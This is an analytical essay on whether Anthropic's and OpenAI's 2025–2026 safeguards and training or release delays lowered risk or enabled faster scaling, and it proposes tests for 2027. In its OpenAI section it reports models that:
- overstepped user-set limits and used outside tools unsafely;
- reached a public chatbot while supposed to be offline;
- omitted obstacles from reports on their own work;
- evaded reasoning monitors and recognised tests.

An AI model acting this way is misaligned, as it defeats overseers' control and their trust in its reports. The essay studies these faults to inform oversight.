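Safety margins have narrowed since May 2025. In August 2026 Anthropic was still protecting its weights at the ASL-3 level, although its best models were far more capable than Opus 4. Mowshowitz objects that the safeguards still don't cover targeted attacks by governments, even though the theft of Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 would be extremely bad. Stronger models have offset part of whatever risk reduction the security controls achieved in 2025. Some of those models would have been built without the safeguards, so not all of the offset is an effect of the safeguards.

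**Incidents** add almost no evidence about whether the safeguards lowered risk. A year without a catastrophe was very likely with or without them, and for eleven months Anthropic wasn't looking at its contractors' conversations.

**Evidence of motive** is mixed. Anthropic chose to apply ASL-3 to its next top model before it knew how dangerous that model would be, which suggests caution. But a company that planned to release the model on schedule whatever the tests showed would have prepared the same way. At launch, Anthropic didn't describe the safeguards as the reason it could release Opus 4, although it did give safeguards as the reason it could release Fable 5 a year later.

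| Question | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Was Opus 4 safer with ASL-3 than it would have been without? | Yes, though by less than Anthropic believed at the time | High, about 95% |
| Did the safeguards lower expected risk in the first year, compared with what Anthropic would otherwise have done? | Probably, with some of the improvement spent | Low, about 60% |
| Had stronger models used up part of the security improvement by August 2026? | Yes | Moderate, about 80% |

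The estimated probability that the safeguards lowered risk is above half, at 60%, because an unguarded release would have been much worse than a short delay, and interim measures would probably have been less reliable than the finished ones. It is no higher than that because the RSP ruled out an unguarded release and Anthropic had a weaker model ready to sell. Finding a dated internal plan to hold Opus 4 until the autumn if the filters failed would reverse this conclusion. Finding a plan to launch in May under ASL-2 would make it nearly certain.

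## Worked case: the delays at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back on safety grounds, and it isn't yet clear what they will do with the safeguards they have improved in the meantime. An observer can therefore decide now which findings would show that the improvement lowered risk and which would show that it enabled faster scaling. Anyone judging the launch of Claude Opus 4 today, by contrast, knows what followed it and may be tempted to choose measures that support a conclusion they already hold.

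### What Anthropic announced

In his essay of November 30, 2026, Amodei presented several steps as a voluntary start on the laws he wants. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It did so mainly to gain time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller-scale research continues, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

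Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes this passage but describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model, although they apply to the start of training. An observer who confused the two would expect a launch in January, when the model will at best have begun training.

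The passage on the release pause gives no start date. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all customers on November 9, so either the pause began in the following three weeks or it doesn't cover such updates. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Safety researchers may use the model as soon as Anthropic approves it for internal use.

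Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. The first group came mainly from the teams that train and run its models and will stay in the new work indefinitely (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The number of fixes is weak evidence of the remaining risk, which depends on how many flaws there were and how serious they were.

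Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to the Associated Press, so investors may not have expected the delays to cost much. But a share price can move for many reasons on a single day, and the company had been listed for less than two weeks.

### Six weeks of delay, or three days

A six-week delay in training puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to the AI Futures Project's modeling, which Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

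His main reason is that research doesn't stop. When the training run starts in January, it can use whatever Anthropic's researchers have learned since November, so the model will arrive later but be better than the one they would have trained in November. The company does lose the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. The estimate of 2 to 3 days is 5 to 7% of 42 days, which is roughly the loss to expect if research went 5 to 7% slower for six weeks than it would have with the new model. The estimate covers only the training delay, and moving more than 100 people out of the teams that build models may slow research further.

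Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the estimate, but the two claims are compatible, because a company could lose customers and part of its lead in six weeks without a new product even if the research that leads to dangerous capabilities hardly slows.

The shorter wait could matter more, because it applies again to each new frontier model and directly limits the use of AI to improve AI. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept the 14-day rule throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that to delay the first milestone by about 2 months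 and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months, assuming the requirement starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the level of capability he fears. Six waits would delay progress by at most 84 days, and by less in practice because researchers can keep using the previous model. The wait also adds no delay if Anthropic would have spent those two weeks testing the model anyway. To measure its effect, an observer would need to know how soon after training Anthropic began using earlier models for research.

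### A pause that better filters will end

In May 2025, nobody outside Anthropic knew whether it would have held Opus 4 back without better safeguards. This time, Amodei has said that the company is holding models back because of its filters. If better filters end the pause, Anthropic will have used them at least partly to release a model, as it planned.

The filters may still lower total risk, because Anthropic can also use them on models already on sale. Suppose those models cause 10 units of harm a year and a new filter halves that to 5. The model Anthropic has held back would cause 8 units with the old filter and 4 with the new one. If Anthropic installs the new filter everywhere and launches the model, total harm falls from 10 units a year to 9.

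| What Anthropic would have done without the new filter | Harm without the filter | Harm with the filter and no other change | Actual harm | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the model back | 10 | 5 | 9 | 80% |
| Launched it anyway | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0% |

Amodei's statement supports the top row, but a pause can end for other reasons. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company has to maintain its safety values while managing Wall Street's expectations. Without a better filter, Anthropic might wait three months and then decide that the old filter was good enough. An observer who thinks the two rows are equally likely should expect harm of 14 units without the filter, and 7 with the filter if nothing else changed. Actual harm of 9 units then gives an offset share of about 29%.

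Rivals can improve the result for the whole industry by losing customers to the new Claude model, or worsen it by rushing out a poorly protected model in response. An observer should therefore record what other companies release both during and after the pause.

Anthropic could also end the pause by lowering its standard. The passage that Johnson quotes doesn't define the standard in numbers, so outsiders can't tell from it how good the filters have to be. If Anthropic published the highest attack success rate it would accept before it finished testing, outsiders could tell at a later launch whether the filters had met that standard or Anthropic had lowered it.

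### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI has already gone through a similar sequence. In late September 2026, it dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done.

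The faults were partly side effects of an improvement. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up before finishing a task, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles without also overstepping its authority. A company can't solve this problem just by adding a filter before launch, because the agent's unsafe behavior is closely related to the persistence that makes it useful.

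OpenAI had separately paused some work on its most powerful models after an incident on September 20. A research model, not GPT-6.1 Astra, reached a public chatbot during training even though it was supposed to be offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI resumed training after cutting off its models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

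OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after news of the canceled launch. OpenAI's documents show that both capability and safeguards had changed. The capability and price figures below come from its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The safety findings come from the model's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra | Direction |
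|---|---|---|
| Multistep professional work | 5.2 points higher, at less than a third of the cost | More capable |
| Scientific work on a computer | 9 percentage points higher, at less than a third of the cost | More capable |
| AI self-improvement | First released model to reach OpenAI's "high" threshold | More capable |
| Price of input and output | 20% lower | Probably wider use |
| Most alignment tests | Similar | Little change |
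| Reports on its own work | More likely to leave out known obstacles | Worse |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Fell in testing, and OpenAI then adjusted what the model refuses | Worse, then at least partly repaired |
| Monitoring of its written reasoning | Better at evading monitors in some tests | Worse |
| Safeguards around the model | "Our strongest safeguards yet" | Better, by OpenAI's account |

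These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, the last version OpenAI had released. Measuring what OpenAI achieved during the delay would require comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with the canceled GPT-6.1 instead. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 partly because the model communicated badly about its work, yet GPT-6.2 reports obstacles less reliably than GPT-6 does. GPT-6.1 may have been even worse at this, or OpenAI may have decided that stronger monitoring made up for the fault.

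GPT-6 Astra was a mixed baseline. OpenAI had found it safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when users made harmful requests, but the UK AI Security Institute had found it more likely to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations. Alignment scores similar to GPT-6 Astra's therefore don't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra had no serious problems.

Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since tests become less reliable as models get better at recognizing them. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor. Gray Swan found a low cheating rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, but its figure for GPT-6 Astra is too imprecise to show whether the rate had fallen.

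OpenAI's delay kept a model with known faults from the public, and the company gave up an October launch. But the improvements that followed went into a release that was more capable and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, and not clearly better aligned. The published evidence suggests that OpenAI used most of those improvements to scale faster rather than to lower risk. That conclusion would change if outside tests showed that the safeguards around the model had improved more than its abilities.

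### Tests for 2027

The table lists what an observer should look for at Anthropic. The cutoffs are judgment calls, and others would be defensible, but an observer who fixes them now can't adjust them later to fit the results.

| Date of check | Measure and starting point | Banked | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day the release pause ends | Attack success rate multiplied by the unprotected model's score on dangerous tasks, compared with Fable 5.2 | At least 25% lower | The same or higher |
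| Same day | Time that vetted defenders have the model before the public; recent models had none | 60 days or more | None |
| June 30, 2027 | The 100 or more staff now moving to safety work | At least 80% still there | Fewer than half still there |
| August 2027 | Anthropic's four risk ratings, all "low" in August 2026 | At least one lower and none higher | None lower |
| December 31, 2027 | Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, including internal models; 174 in November 2026 | 198 or less | Above 202 |
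| December 31, 2027 | The 14-day wait | Applied to every frontier model, or lengthened | Dropped or skipped |

The measure in the top row multiplies the share of attacks that succeed against the filter by the model's score on dangerous tasks. If the filter halves the share of attacks that succeed, but the new model scores 60% on dangerous tasks instead of 40%, the product falls by 25%. If the new model scored 80%, the product would not fall. To compare two filters, testers need to use the same model and tools for both, and they need a large sample. The best filter that Anthropic has described had about 5 serious vulnerabilities per million attempts. Testers would need about 4 million attempts on each filter to distinguish a halving of that rate from luck.

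Anthropic will score 198 at the end of 2027 if it keeps gaining 1.76 points a month, its average since May 2025. A score of 198 or lower would mean that better safeguards had not visibly sped the company up. The gap between 198 and 202 allows for the uncertainty in individual scores. The index can't detect the training delay, because six weeks of progress at this rate is only about 2.4 points. A score above 202 could have a cause other than better safeguards, such as AI doing more of the research, so the observer should check whether OpenAI sped up by a similar amount.

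Some evidence will come in January, before any of these dates. If Anthropic extends the training delay, safety is probably still the constraint. If training starts on time, Anthropic may have met its goals or set them low, and only a list of goals published beforehand could show which.

An observer should say that Anthropic banked its gains only if at least five of the six rows, including the top one, come up "banked". A row with a missing figure can't count as banked. If each row were an independent coin toss, five or more would come up "banked" about 11% of the time. The rows aren't fully independent, so even this result wouldn't be proof. If Anthropic loosens its filter standard or a relevant capability threshold in the month before a launch, the observer should record that the company accepted more risk, whatever the other rows show.

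For OpenAI, the best test is to compare the last Astra model it releases before July 2027 with GPT-6.2 Astra on four weaknesses: leaving obstacles out of reports, giving in to jailbreaks, recognizing tests, and evading monitors. If the new model is more capable but improves on at most one of these, OpenAI has again used its safety work to build a stronger product. If it improves on at least three, and outside testers confirm this, OpenAI has probably used some of that work to lower risk. Improvement on two would be inconclusive. If there is another incident, the time between the monitoring alert and the end of the training run is also worth recording, with two and a half hours as the baseline.

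### How the companies' own proposals would help

Several of these tests depend on information that only the companies have. Amodei wants the law to require companies to give evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that they can check whether safety practices work as described. According to Johnson, Anthropic already hosts METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture on these terms. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has promised to admit independent evaluators too.

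Such evaluators could confirm when Anthropic finished the models it is holding back, when the new filter passed its tests, and whether anyone used a new model for capabilities research during the 14 days. They could also count how many transferred staff stayed in safety work. Most usefully, they could keep a copy of the release plan from before the filter was ready and publish it after the launch. Mowshowitz warns that neither company is giving its evaluators full employee-like access, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. Companies may be especially reluctant to share release plans because they are commercially sensitive.

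Amodei also proposes that companies assess alignment, monitoring and security risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. If they published the date and main findings of each assessment, an observer could compare model generations without waiting for a public launch. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify these assessments tightly enough to stop an uncooperative company from gaming them.

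On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, The Next Web reported. With competitors on a common scale, an observer could see how long a company had waited at a limit and whether a safeguard upgrade had let it move on. But the result would depend on the scale. OpenAI suggested measuring how well a model predicts text, which misses much of what later training adds, as Kaplan has objected.

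Both companies' plans would let developers proceed once their safeguards were good enough. Amodei also considered limiting how much computing power companies may use for AI research, but Johnson reports that he is more enthusiastic about blocking models that lack matching safeguards, because this gives companies a reason to develop better safeguards. It also means that companies will use many of those improvements to scale further. Lifland prefers a cap on research computing. If the cap stayed the same however good a company's safeguards became, the company could not get more research computing by building a better filter, and more of the improvement would go toward lowering risk. The company would also have less commercial reason to build the filter.
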